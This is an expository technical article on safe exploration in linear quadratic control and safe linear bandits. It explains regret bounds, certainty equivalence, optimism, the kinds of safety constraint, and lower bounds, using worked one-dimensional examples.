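# Safe exploration in linear quadratic control: when a learner under safety constraints keeps its guarantees

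## What does it mean to explore safely while learning to control a system?

Safe exploration means learning how a system responds by acting on it, while keeping it out of states that would cause damage. The problem arises when a controller doesn't fully know the system it runs, such as a drone that must hold its position in wind or a heating system that must keep a room within a temperature range. The controller must vary its commands to learn how the system responds, and some of those commands could cause damage. The learning half is an old problem that the control theorist Feldbaum posed as dual control, in which the same input must both steer the system and yield information about it. Computing the best dual controller is intractable in general, as Bartos, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards*, so researchers who want theorems work with simpler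 models. One of the simplest with continuous states and inputs is linear quadratic control.

### A linear system with a quadratic cost

At each time step $t$ the controller measures a state $x_t$ (for the drone, its distance from the target and its velocity) and applies an input $u_t$. The next state is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t ,$$

where $w_t$ is a random disturbance with mean zero, also called noise. The matrices $A$ and $B$ fix the dynamics, and the learner does not know them. Each step costs $x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t$, with known positive definite matrices $Q$ and $R$. The controller therefore pays for being away from zero and for effort, and a deviation twice as large costs four times as much.

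A linear feedback controller sets $u_t = -Kx_t$ for a fixed matrix $K$, the gain. If $A$ and $B$ are known and there are no constraints, the best controller has this form, and its gain comes from a matrix $P$ that solves the Riccati equation:

$$P = Q + A^\top P A - A^\top P B (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A, \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A .$$

Finding this controller is the linear quadratic regulator problem, or LQR.

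The smallest interesting instance has one dimension, $a = b = 1$, state and input costs of 1, and Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t$, and each step costs $x_t^2 + u_t^2$. Left alone, the state is a random walk and drifts ever further from zero. Under $u_t = -Kx_t$ it follows $x_{t+1} = (1-K)x_t + w_t$, where $1-K$ is the closed-loop factor, the share of the present state that survives into the next step. In the long run the variance $s$ of the state has to satisfy $s = (1-K)^2 s + 1$, which gives $s = 1/(2K - K^2)$ for any gain between 0 and 2. The average cost per step is then

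$$J(K) = (1 + K^2)\,s = \frac{1 + K^2}{2K - K^2} .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $K^2 + K = 1$, so the best gain is $K \approx 0.618$. The closed-loop factor is then 0.382, the state variance 1.171 and the average cost 1.618. The Riccati equation gives the same gain. It reduces to $P^2 = P + 1$, so $P \approx 1.618$ and $K = P/(1+P) \approx 0.618$. A gain of 1, which comes up again later, cancels the whole state at every step, but its average cost is 2 because of the control effort.

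Regret measures the extra cost a learner incurs because it doesn't know $A$ and $B$. It is the learner's total cost over $T$ steps minus the cost of a benchmark controller that knows the system. Without constraints, the usual benchmark is $T$ times the optimal average cost. In the example, that comes to 16,180 over 10,000 steps, so a learner with a total cost of 16,500 has a regret of 320. Some of that may be due to chance, since even the optimal controller's realised cost differs from its expected value by an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average excess cost per step goes to zero, and the learner ends up controlling the system about as well as the benchmark does. The average excess doesn't go to zero if regret grows in proportion to $T$.

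### What the data reveal

The learner's record consists of states, inputs and the states that followed. Least squares picks the parameters that best predict each next state from the state and input before it, usually with a small penalty of weight $\lambda$ for straying from an initial guess. In one dimension, write $\theta = (a, b)$ and $z_k = (x_k, u_k)$. Bartos and colleagues use a bound on the error of the estimate $\hat\theta_t$ that takes this form when the state is one-dimensional:

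$$(\hat\theta_t - \theta)^\top V_t (\hat\theta_t - \theta) \le \beta_t^2, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k<t} z_k z_k^\top ,$$

$$\beta_t = \sigma\sqrt{2\log\frac{\det(V_t)^{1/2}}{\delta\,\det(\lambda I)^{1/2}}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}} .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the initial guess was within $1/\lambda$ of the truth, the true parameters satisfy the inequality at all times simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$. The parameters that satisfy it form an ellipse around the estimate, called the confidence set. Its radius $\beta_t$ grows very slowly, so its shape depends almost entirely on $V_t$, which adds up how much the states and inputs have varied in each direction. The ellipse is narrower in directions where they varied more. Control theorists use the term "excitation" for variation rich enough to identify every parameter.

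A learner that uses a fixed linear controller cannot identify $a$ and $b$ separately. When $u_t = -Kx_t$ at every step, the input is always the same multiple of the state, so the data determine only $a - bK$. With a gain of $K = 0.5$, the true system in the example has $a - 0.5b = 0.5$, and any other pair that satisfies this equation, such as $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.6$, predicts the next state equally well.

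Certainty equivalence means acting as if the current estimate were the true system. Each update takes little computation because it only requires solving one Riccati equation, but a learner that does nothing else can get stuck. *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems* (Abbasi-Yadkori, 2012) shows this with two actions, one with a random loss and one with a fixed loss somewhat above the random loss's average. The learner tries each once. If the random loss comes out higher than the fixed one on that trial, the learner never returns to the better action, because the fixed loss stays below the only loss it has seen from that action.

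The pair $(0.8, 0.6)$ is the same trap in the control problem. Its optimal gain is exactly 0.5. When a learner that holds this estimate applies that gain, the true system has a closed-loop factor of 0.5, just as the estimate predicts. The average cost is 1.667 instead of 1.618, so regret grows by about 0.049 at every step for as long as the learner keeps this estimate. Bartos and colleagues give this failure as the reason plain certainty equivalence needs help, for instance from random noise added to the input.

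Optimism means acting as if the most favourable parameters in the confidence set were the true ones. The learner searches the set for the system with the lowest optimal cost and applies that system's optimal gain. In the trap above, every pair on the line $a - 0.5b = 0.5$ predicts a cost of 1.667 for the gain 0.5, and every pair except $(0.8, 0.6)$ has some other gain that would do better. So $(0.8, 0.6)$ has the highest optimal cost on the line, and an optimistic learner chooses a different pair as long as others remain possible. Suppose it chooses $a = 1.25$ and $b = 1.5$, which has a predicted cost of 1.539 under a gain of 0.647. The predicted closed-loop factor under that gain is 0.280, but the true factor is 0.353, and with enough data the discrepancy rules the pair out. Either the cost is as low as predicted, or the learner gets evidence against the pair it chose. Abbasi-Yadkori and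 Szepesvári (2011) used this idea in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* to prove what they believed was the first regret bound for the problem, of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors.

### What counts as staying safe

So far, the learner can try the gain 0.647 or a much worse one. A safety constraint prevents this, and such constraints take several forms that are easy to confuse.

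A robust constraint is a limit on the state or input that must hold for every disturbance in a known bounded set. Li, Das and colleagues (2021) define safety as meeting such constraints in *Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees*. Suppose the noise in the example were uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which also has variance 1. Starting from zero, the gain 0.618 would keep the state from exceeding $1.73/0.618 = 2.80$, so a limit of 3 would hold for every possible noise sequence.

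With Gaussian noise, no controller can guarantee that the state stays between −3 and 3 forever, even one that knows the system exactly. The next state is $x_t + u_t$ plus noise. The controller can set $x_t + u_t$ to any value but cannot affect the noise. Its best choice is to make $x_t + u_t$ zero, and even then the noise pushes the state outside the interval with probability 0.27% at each step. Over 1,000 steps the chance of never leaving is about 7%, and it goes to zero as the run gets longer. Wider limits only delay this, because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

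A chance constraint is weaker, requiring only that the limit hold at each step with at least a stated probability. Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic*, apply chance constraints to inputs as well as states, because a linear controller that reacts to unbounded noise will occasionally exceed any fixed input limit. In the example, the gain 0.618 keeps the state between −3 and 3 with probability 99.4% at each step, so it satisfies a 99% chance constraint, but the state will still break the limit five or six times in 1,000 steps on average. Whether that counts as safe depends on the consequences of breaking the limit, which may be acceptable for a room that gets a little too warm but hardly for a drone next to a wall.

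An expected-state constraint limits the expected next state, given the present state and input. In one dimension it reads

$$D_L \le a x_t + b u_t \le D_U .$$

The noise drops out because its mean is zero, so a controller that knows $a$ and $b$ can satisfy the constraint with certainty under any noise. The constraint alone does not bound the actual state. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2024) connects limits on the expected state to limits on the actual state. If the noise never exceeds $\bar w$ in size, a limit on the actual state is equivalent to an expected-state limit that is tighter by $\bar w$ on each side. For unbounded noise, the paper tightens the limit by a quantile of the noise, chosen so that the chance of any violation in the whole run stays below a set level. For instance, keeping the expected next state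 between −0.94 and 0.94 keeps the example's state between −5 and 5 for 1,000 steps with probability 95%. The quantile grows with the length of the run, so limits on the actual state have to widen with $T$ to remain feasible.

A learner can't be certain of satisfying even the expected-state constraint, because after any finite amount of data with Gaussian noise, every pair $(a, b)$ remains possible, however unlikely. Schiffer and Janson therefore require the learner to be safe with a probability that approaches one, while the benchmark, which already knows $(a, b)$, must be safe with probability one.

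### Regret against what?

Constraints make it harder to choose a benchmark for the learner. The unconstrained optimal controller may violate the constraints, so comparing the learner with it would be unfair. The best safe controller would be the natural choice, but it has no closed form even for a known system, and Li and colleagues note that nobody can compute it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore compare the learner with the best controller in a class they can handle. Li and colleagues use stable linear controllers that satisfy the robust constraint. Hutchinson and colleagues use stable linear controllers that must satisfy the same chance constraints as the learner.

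The class can make a large difference to the regret. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in the second part of *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, observe that under unbounded noise and an expected-state constraint, the only safe linear controller is the one with $K = a/b$. Any other gain leaves a fraction of the state in place, and since the state can be arbitrarily large, so can the amount left. In the example, the safe controller has gain 1 and an average cost of 2.

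Suppose the expected next state must stay between −1 and 1. A truncated linear controller could use the gain 0.618 and correct the input only when the expected next state would otherwise cross a limit. With this gain, the correction is needed only when the state is above 2.62 or below −2.62, which happens in fewer than 2% of steps, and the average cost stays at about 1.62. A learner whose average cost stays at 1.9 per step appears successful against the best safe linear controller, with a regret of −1,000 over 10,000 steps. Against the truncated controller, its regret over the same period is about +2,800 and grows in proportion to time, so by that measure it has failed to learn.

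How weak the linear benchmark is also depends on the noise. With the same limits and the uniform noise from before, the linear controller with gain 0.634 is safe and has a cost of 1.619, barely above the unconstrained optimum. Linear controllers do badly again when the limits are lopsided, such as when a wall is close on one side and the other side is open, because they treat both sides alike. A benchmark can also be too strong. Abbasi-Yadkori gives the example of online prediction, where any learner can have regret proportional to $T$ against a competitor that picks the best answer for each round in hindsight. A regret bound for constrained control therefore means little unless we know which controllers it compares the learner with and which constraint they obey.

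### Inputs the learner can show to be safe

A learner that knew nothing about $a$ and $b$ could not guarantee safety past the first step. If the state starts at zero, an input of zero keeps the expected next state at zero whatever the parameters are. But the noise then moves the state, and from there every input breaks the limits for some pair $(a, b)$. All the works above therefore assume some prior knowledge. Li and colleagues start from a bounded set of possible systems that contains the true one, and Schiffer and Janson also assume a known controller that is safe enough to use while the first data come in.

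Suppose the learner in the example knows at the start that $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the limits on the expected next state are −1 and 1, and the state is 2. If the learner knew the system exactly, it could safely use any input between −3 and −1, including the unconstrained optimum, $-0.618 \times 2 = -1.236$. But it has to choose an input that is safe for every possible pair of $a$ and $b$. If $a$ is 1.2 and $b$ is 0.8, the input must be at most −1.75 to keep the expected next state from exceeding 1. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 1.2, the input must be at least −2.17 to keep it from falling below −1. The learner can therefore only be sure of inputs between −2.17 and −1.75, which exclude the optimum even though it is safe. Beyond a state of 2.5, no input is safe for every pair, and noise of variance 1 takes the state there at least once in about 80 steps on average, so this much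 prior knowledge is not enough to run the system for long.

Better estimates would widen the range of inputs that the learner can prove safe. If it knew both parameters to within 0.05, that range would run from −2.76 to −1.16 at a state of 2 and would include the optimum. To get estimates that accurate, the learner needs inputs that vary enough to separate $a$ from $b$, but until then it may choose them only from the narrower range. The central question is whether a learner restricted this way can still gather information fast enough for its regret to grow no faster than that of an unconstrained learner.

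## How fast can a controller learn when nothing constrains it?

Without a safety constraint, the best algorithms have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better on every system. In the example, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000 over a million steps, while the optimal controller's total cost is 1,618,000. A safety constraint might rule out the methods that unconstrained learners use to reach this rate.

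### The optimistic algorithm

The algorithm in *Regret Bounds for the Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* turns optimism into a fixed routine. It needs a bound on the size of the unknown parameters and a bound on the noise, and it considers only systems that their own optimal gain stabilizes with some margin. In the version that Abbasi-Yadkori sets out, the learner does the following at each step:

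1. Compare the determinant of the data matrix $V_t$ with its value at the last policy update. If it has not more than doubled, keep the current gain and go to step 4.
2. Compute the least-squares estimate and the confidence set around it.
3. Search the confidence set for a system whose optimal average cost is within $1/\sqrt{t}$ of the lowest in the set, and adopt that system's optimal gain.
4. Apply the input, observe the next state, and add the new data to $V_t$.

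In one dimension the confidence ellipse has area $\pi\beta_t^2/\sqrt{\det V_t}$, and $\beta_t$ hardly changes, so doubling the determinant shrinks the ellipse's area by about 29%. Waiting for the determinant to double keeps policy changes rare, which matters because the state needs time to settle after each change, and until then the average cost can differ from what the chosen model predicts. If states and inputs stay about as large as under the optimal gain, and $\lambda = 1$, the determinant can double at most 39 times in a million steps.

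The proof compares the cost the chosen model predicts with the cost the learner incurs. As long as the true system lies in the confidence set, the model's optimal cost exceeds the true optimal cost by no more than the search tolerance, which adds at most $2\sqrt{T}$ to the regret over the run. Any other regret comes from a gap between predicted and actual cost. Noise alone causes a gap of order $\sqrt{T}$. Policy changes add very little because there are few of them.

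That leaves the model's errors in predicting the next state. A large error requires a state and input in a direction where $V_t$ is still small. The same state and input then enlarge $V_t$ in that direction, so large errors cannot recur often. Abbasi-Yadkori shows that the squared errors sum to no more than a power of $\log T$. In this proof, however, the regret depends on the sum of the errors, not the sum of their squares. If the squares sum to $C$, the errors sum to at most $\sqrt{CT}$, and they reach that limit when they are all equal. With $C = 100$ and a million steps, each error would be 0.01 and the sum would be 10,000.

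The proof must also show that the state doesn't grow uncontrollably while the learner applies gains designed for the wrong system, but it shows this only with high probability. In the remaining cases the state can grow exponentially, so the theorem doesn't bound expected regret.

Step 3 is hard to compute because the search is not a convex problem. Mania, Tu and Recht knew of no efficient method for the algorithm when they reviewed it in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). Abbasi-Yadkori had used gradient descent, without a guarantee that it finds the right system. Cohen, Koren and Mansour replaced the search with a semidefinite programme, and *Efficient Optimistic Exploration in Linear-Quadratic Regulators via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2020) offers another efficient version. Thompson sampling skips the search and draws a system at random from around the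 estimate. Abeille and Lazaric proved a $\sqrt{T}$ bound for it in *Improved Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Linear Quadratic Control Problems*, for the case where the state has one dimension.

### Systems that look the same under good control

A learner that uses a fixed gain $K$ can learn only $a - bK$, even when $K$ is the best gain. For example, if it applies $u_t = -0.618x_t$ at every step, it cannot distinguish $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ from $(1.309, 1.5)$, because both have the closed-loop factor 0.382.

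The two systems need different controllers. For $(1.309, 1.5)$ the best gain is 0.683, with an average cost of 1.596. A learner that kept the gain at 0.618 would have an average cost of 1.618, which is 0.022 higher per step, or about 22,000 over a million steps. If the true system is $(1, 1)$, moving to 0.683 raises the average cost by about 0.012. So the learner needs to know which system it faces, but it can't find out while it uses 0.618, the optimal gain for $(1, 1)$.

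Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, describe such pairs of systems in any dimension. Take any matrix $\Delta$ of the same shape as $B$. Under the gain $K$, the system $(A + \Delta K,\; B + \Delta)$ has the same closed-loop matrix as $(A, B)$:

$$(A + \Delta K) - (B + \Delta)K = A - BK .$$

The pair $(1.309, 1.5)$ corresponds to $\Delta = 0.5$. For small $\Delta$, the best gain in the example changes by about $0.24\,\Delta$. In one dimension, the best gain changes to first order unless the optimal closed-loop factor is zero, which means the optimal controller cancels the whole state at each step.

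An optimistic learner would switch away from the gain 0.618 here because the system $(1.309, 1.5)$ has the lower optimal cost. It therefore needs no artificial noise to tell the two systems apart.

### What it costs to tell them apart

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives an exact formula for expected regret that covers both exploration and a wrong gain. The formula squares the difference between the learner's input and the input that the optimal controller would apply in the same state, weights it by $R + B^\top P B$, and sums the expected values over all steps of the run. In the example, the weight is 2.618 except in the last few steps.

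For instance, the gain 0.5 is too low by 0.118, and under it the state has variance 1.333. The excess cost is therefore $2.618 \times 0.118^2 \times 1.333 = 0.049$ per step, the same as for the trap in the previous section. Halving the error in the gain reduces the excess to 0.011, slightly less than a quarter of that. The optimum is flat, so a small error in the gain has a much smaller effect on the cost. Mania and colleagues proved that under certainty equivalence, in any dimension, the excess cost per step is at most proportional to the square of the parameter error once that error is small enough. An error of size $\nu$ that persists for the whole run therefore adds about $T\nu^2$ to the total cost.

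To reduce that error, the learner has to deviate from $u_t = -0.618x_t$. Write $e_t$ for the deviation at step $t$. Then

$$x_{t+1} = 0.382\,x_t + b\,e_t + w_t ,$$

for every system that shares the closed-loop factor, so the deviations amount to an experiment on $b$. The noise has variance 1, which gives the estimate of $b$ a standard error of $1/\sqrt{\sum e_t^2}$. To get the error down to $\nu$, the learner needs squared deviations that sum to $1/\nu^2$, and by the formula for regret it pays about that much for them, up to a constant. Altogether,

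$$\text{regret} \approx T\nu^2 + \frac{1}{\nu^2} .$$

The sum is smallest at $\nu = T^{-1/4}$, where both terms equal $\sqrt{T}$. For $T = 1{,}000{,}000$, the learner should therefore estimate $b$ to within about 0.03, which gives a regret of order 1,000. If it stops exploring at an error of 0.1, exploration adds only 100 to the regret, but the poor controller adds 10,000. At an error of 0.01, exploration adds 10,000 and the controller adds 100. With the example's constants, a learner that explores first and then keeps its gain fixed would have a regret of about 1,300, less than 0.1% of the optimal controller's total cost.

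The regret rate depends on the square in $T\nu^2$. Mania and colleagues compare certainty equivalence with an earlier method by Dean and colleagues, who used a robust controller designed to tolerate every system within the error bounds. The available bound on that controller's excess cost was proportional to $\nu$, as is the cost of tightening a constraint. Balancing $T\nu$ against $1/\nu^2$ gives $\nu = T^{-1/3}$ and regret of order $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 for a million steps. But the robust controller tolerates larger errors, while certainty equivalence is guaranteed to stabilize the true system only when $\nu$ is much smaller. A learner with little data therefore has good reason to use the robust controller despite its worse rate.

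### Adding noise to the input

The simplest way to produce the deviations is to draw them at random. The learner takes the certainty-equivalent gain $\hat K$ and applies

$$u_t = -\hat K x_t + \eta_t ,$$

where $\eta_t$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Over $T$ steps the squared deviations sum to about $T\sigma^2$, which is also roughly what they cost. They leave a squared estimation error of about $1/(T\sigma^2)$, and the resulting errors in the gain cost about $1/\sigma^2$ over the run. Mania and colleagues balance $1/\sigma^2$ against $T\sigma^2$ by letting the variance shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$, and again the regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. This method also avoids the search that makes optimism expensive.

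Simchowitz and Foster refine this method. Their learner starts with a given controller that stabilizes the true system and works in epochs, each twice as long as the one before. In the early epochs it applies this controller with added noise, until its estimates are good enough for certainty equivalence to be reliable. After that, it re-estimates the system after every epoch, computes a new gain, and lowers the noise. In one dimension, the noise variance in an epoch of $\tau$ steps is about $1/\sqrt{\tau}$. In an epoch of 524,288 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.037, compared with about 0.67 for the input.

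It is surprising that such undirected exploration is enough. In multi-armed and linear bandits, where actions don't affect later states, random exploration gives regret that grows faster than the best possible rate. In general reinforcement learning with finitely many states, it can take time exponential in the length of the task. Linear control is easier because the cost is flat near the optimum, so small input noise adds little cost but still provides information about $B$.

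The system's own noise also does part of the work. It keeps moving the state, and from those movements the learner can estimate the closed-loop matrix whether or not it explores. Suppose the state has $d_x$ dimensions and the input $d_u$. The closed-loop matrix has $d_x^2$ entries, and the squared error in each falls like $1/t$, so all of them together add only about $d_x^2 \log T$ to the regret. The matrix $\Delta$ has $d_x d_u$ entries, and the learner can estimate those only through the added noise, which must vary in all $d_u$ input directions. The regret is therefore about

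$$d_x^2 \log T + \frac{d_x d_u}{\sigma^2} + d_u T \sigma^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = \sqrt{d_x/T}$, the two terms that contain $\sigma^2$ both equal $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$, or about $14\sqrt{T}$ for a system with 12 states and 4 inputs. The bound that Simchowitz and Foster attribute to the earlier analysis of Mania and colleagues is of order $\sqrt{(d_x + d_u)^3\, T}$, or $64\sqrt{T}$ for the same system. The original optimistic bound depends exponentially on the dimension.

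Simchowitz and Foster also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{d_u^2 d_x T}$ in general, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system. For every algorithm and every system that is not too degenerate, there is another system within a distance proportional to $T^{-1/4}$ on which the expected regret is at least of this order. This distance has the same scale as the best $\nu$ above.

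These matching bounds establish how regret grows, but they predict its size poorly on a short run. In the example, the theorem that bounds the excess cost of certainty equivalence applies only once the errors in $a$ and $b$ are below 0.0017. Reaching that accuracy in $b$ with deviations of variance 1 takes about 360,000 steps. The theorem then bounds the excess cost per step by about 6,700 times the squared error, whereas the true factor for small errors is less than 4. Learners can do far better than the proven constants suggest, but measuring how much better requires experiments.

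### Why the rate is not logarithmic

Before this lower bound, researchers had conjectured that regret could grow as slowly as a power of $\log T$. This was plausible because the optimum is flat, which makes the excess cost proportional to the squared error for small errors. If every step gave free information about every parameter, both would be about $1/t$ after $t$ steps, up to constants, and the total excess cost would be about $\log T$, which is about 14 for a million steps. The learner does get this free information about the closed-loop matrix.

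It can't happen with $\Delta$, because there the learner's regret limits how much information it gets. Suppose an algorithm had an expected regret of 50 on the system $(1, 1)$ over a million steps. Its squared deviations could then sum to only about 19, which leaves a standard error of 0.23 in $b$. No statistical test could then reliably distinguish $(1, 1)$ from $(1.124, 1.2)$, which also has a closed-loop factor of 0.382 under the gain 0.618. On that second system, the gain 0.618 has a per-step cost 0.0052 above the optimum, so an algorithm that treats it like $(1, 1)$ has a regret of about 5,200 over the million steps.

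The same argument works for any $T$. If regret on $(1, 1)$ is of order $\log T$, the learner cannot rule out systems at a distance of about $1/\sqrt{\log T}$, and on some of those its regret is of order $T/\log T$, which is almost linear. It can lower its regret on those systems only by exploring more on $(1, 1)$, and the two regrets balance at order $\sqrt{T}$. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of information. When the optimal controller leaves some relevant parameter unidentified, an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ collects information about it only at the rate $\sqrt{T}$, whereas an ordinary experiment would collect it at the rate $T$.

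The argument holds only when both $a$ and $b$ are unknown. If the learner in the example knows that $b = 1$, it can compute $a = 1$ from the closed-loop factor 0.382 under the gain 0.618, and it has nothing left to explore. If it knows $a$ instead, it can work out $b$ in the same way, provided that the optimal gain isn't zero, since a controller that applies no input learns nothing about $b$. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) gave bounds of order $\log^2 T$ for cases where the learner knows one of the two matrices.

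Liu has since found the exact condition that determines how fast regret grows for systems close to a known one, when the unknown part has a known linear structure. If some small change to the system leaves the closed-loop matrix the same but changes the optimal gain to first order, regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. Otherwise, it is at most logarithmic. In the example with both parameters free, moving from $(1, 1)$ towards $(1.309, 1.5)$ is such a change.

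However, structure doesn't always reduce worst-case regret over a family of systems. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) constructs a family in which one system has an optimal input of zero, while systems on either side of it require opposite actions. Worst-case regret over the family is of order $\sqrt{T}$, even with no penalty on inputs. Removing the system with zero optimal input doesn't change this order, although every remaining system satisfies Liu's condition for logarithmic regret.

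In *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* (2026), Liu shows that regret can grow in proportion to $T$ when the learner sees only noisy measurements of the state. This can happen if the cost includes a part of the state that the learner never observes and the measurements carry no information about how to control it. If the cost instead depends only on the measured output and the input, with fixed positive definite weights, the worst-case rate is again $\sqrt{T}$.

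## Why does a safety constraint threaten optimism, and how does linearity rescue it in bandits?

An optimistic learner plans as if the most favourable parameters in its confidence set were true, but a safe learner must choose actions that satisfy the constraint even under the least favourable ones. These requirements often lead to different actions, and then the usual proof that optimism learns quickly fails. The conflict is easiest to study in a linear bandit, which has actions and rewards but no state.

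### A bandit with a limit on its actions

In each round of a linear bandit, the learner picks an action $x$, a vector with $d$ entries, and receives the reward $r^\top x$ plus noise, where $r$ is an unknown vector. In a safe linear bandit, every action must satisfy $\gamma^\top x \le c$ with high probability. The learner knows $c$ but not $\gamma$, and in most versions it gets a noisy measurement of $\gamma^\top x$ after each round. Regret is the total expected reward from playing the best safe action in every round, minus the total expected reward of the actions the learner took. Each round could be one patient in a clinical trial, with $x$ as the doses of $d$ drugs and $c$ as a limit on toxicity.

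The learner estimates $\gamma$ by least squares as before, with the matrix $V_t$ now built from its actions. With high probability, the estimate of $\gamma^\top x$ is then off by at most

$$w_t(x) = \beta_t \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}$$

for every action $x$ at once. The pessimistic set contains the actions with $\hat\gamma_t^\top x + w_t(x) \le c$, which are safe for every $\gamma$ in the confidence set. The optimistic set contains those with $\hat\gamma_t^\top x - w_t(x) \le c$, which are safe for at least one.

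Suppose there is one drug, the reward equals the dose $x$, and the limit is $\gamma x \le 0.5$. The learner estimates $\gamma$ as 1 with an error of at most 0.1. An optimistic learner would assume that $\gamma$ is 0.9 and choose the dose $0.5/0.9 = 0.556$. But $\gamma$ could also be 1.1, so the pessimistic set only includes doses up to $0.5/1.1 = 0.455$, the largest dose that the learner can verify as safe. If $\gamma$ is 1, the best safe dose is 0.5, which lies outside this set.

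In unconstrained control, the optimistic prediction was at least as good as the true optimum, so regret came mainly from prediction errors. A learner that searches only the pessimistic set loses this guarantee, because the set may not contain the best action. In the example, the learner predicts a reward of 0.455, receives 0.455 on average, and still incurs regret of 0.045 per round. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) calls this loss the regret of safety.

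The difficulty depends on how far the best action lies from the constraint's boundary. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) studies a constraint that keeps the expected reward above a fixed fraction of a baseline's reward. The best action exceeds that minimum by a margin, so it enters the pessimistic set once the estimates are accurate enough. The paper's Thompson sampling algorithm plays the baseline only about $\log T$ times. Under an upper limit such as $\gamma x \le 0.5$, however, the best action often lies exactly on the limit, because a larger dose would earn more. No finite amount of data is then guaranteed to bring that action into the pessimistic set.

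A learner can also get stuck permanently. Suppose there are two drugs that the trial cannot combine. The learner knows drug A well, and its best safe dose has a reward of 0.4. For drug B, the reward again equals the dose and the limit is $\gamma x \le 0.5$, but the learner knows only that $\gamma$ lies between 0.5 and 2. The true value is 1, so the best safe dose of B is 0.5. The learner can verify that B is safe only for doses up to 0.25, which have a lower reward than A's best safe dose. If it compares only verified doses, it chooses A every time and learns nothing more about B. It therefore loses 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

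### Scaling back an optimistic action

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid this trap by being optimistic about the constraint as well as the reward. In each round, their algorithm, ROFUL, does the following:

1. Find the action $\tilde x$ with the highest optimistic reward in the optimistic set.
2. Multiply it by the largest factor $\rho \le 1$ that puts $\rho\tilde x$ in the pessimistic set.
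3. Play $\rho\tilde x$ and update the estimates.

A separate rule allows any action so short that the limit cannot rule it out, whatever $\gamma$ is.

In the two-drug example, the learner notes that $\gamma$ could be as low as 0.5, which would allow a dose of 1 and a reward of 1. That beats A, so it chooses B, but gives only the verified dose of 0.25. Each round of B narrows the range for $\gamma$. Once the learner knows that $\gamma$ is below 1.25, it can verify doses of B above 0.4, and these beat A. If $\gamma$ were 2, the data would eventually rule out every value below 1.25, and the learner would return to A.

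In the example with one drug, the factor is $0.455/0.556 = 0.818$, so the learner gives 18.2% less than the optimistic dose. In the previous section, a loss proportional to the error led to regret of order $T^{2/3}$, because exploration added regret of its own. Exploration adds no separate regret in the bandit, because the learner also learns about $\gamma$ from every scaled-back dose.

If the noise has variance 1 and the dose stays near 0.5, the standard error of $\gamma$ after $t$ rounds is about $2/\sqrt{t}$. A cautious learner might allow for three standard errors, or $6/\sqrt{t}$, which keeps its dose about $3/\sqrt{t}$ below the optimum. The sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$ over $T$ rounds is about $2\sqrt{T}$, so the total loss is about $6\sqrt{T}$. Over a million rounds this comes to 6,000, compared with a total reward of 500,000 from the best dose.

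Scaled-back actions are informative because toxicity is linear in the dose. Measuring $\gamma x$ at any nonzero dose gives an estimate of $\gamma$, and therefore of the toxicity of every other dose. Smaller doses only make the estimate less precise, since the information in a measurement grows with the square of the dose. A dose of 0.455 provides 67% as much information as a dose of 0.556. If the toxicity curve could bend sharply between the two doses, a measurement at the smaller one would provide little information about the larger.

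The same argument works in any number of dimensions. The optimistic action satisfies $\hat\gamma^\top\tilde x - w(\tilde x) \le c$, so its worst-case toxicity is at most $c + 2w(\tilde x)$. Both terms of the worst case shrink in proportion when the learner shrinks the action. It is therefore enough to take

$$\rho = \frac{c}{c + 2w(\tilde x)}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1 - \rho = \frac{2\,w(\rho\tilde x)}{c} .$$

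The share of the action that the learner gives up is therefore at most $2/c$ times the error bound at the action it plays. In the example, the error bound at 0.455 is 0.0455, so the limit is $2 \times 0.0455/0.5$, which is again 18.2%.

The optimistic set contains the best safe action, so the reward that the learner predicts for $\tilde x$ is at least the best achievable reward. Call the predicted reward $R$, and suppose the learner measures rewards as accurately as toxicity. It loses at most $(1-\rho)R$ by scaling back and at most $2w(\rho\tilde x)$ through errors in the predicted reward, so

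$$\text{regret in the round} \le 2\,w(\rho\tilde x)\left(1 + \frac{R}{c}\right) .$$

The remaining step is to sum $w$ over the actions played. If every action has norm at most 1, a standard lemma bounds the sum of $\sqrt{x_t^\top V_t^{-1}x_t}$ by $\sqrt{2dT\log(1+T/d)}$. This holds because, as in unconstrained control, large errors cannot recur often. The radius $\beta_t$ multiplies this bound by about $\sqrt{d}$.

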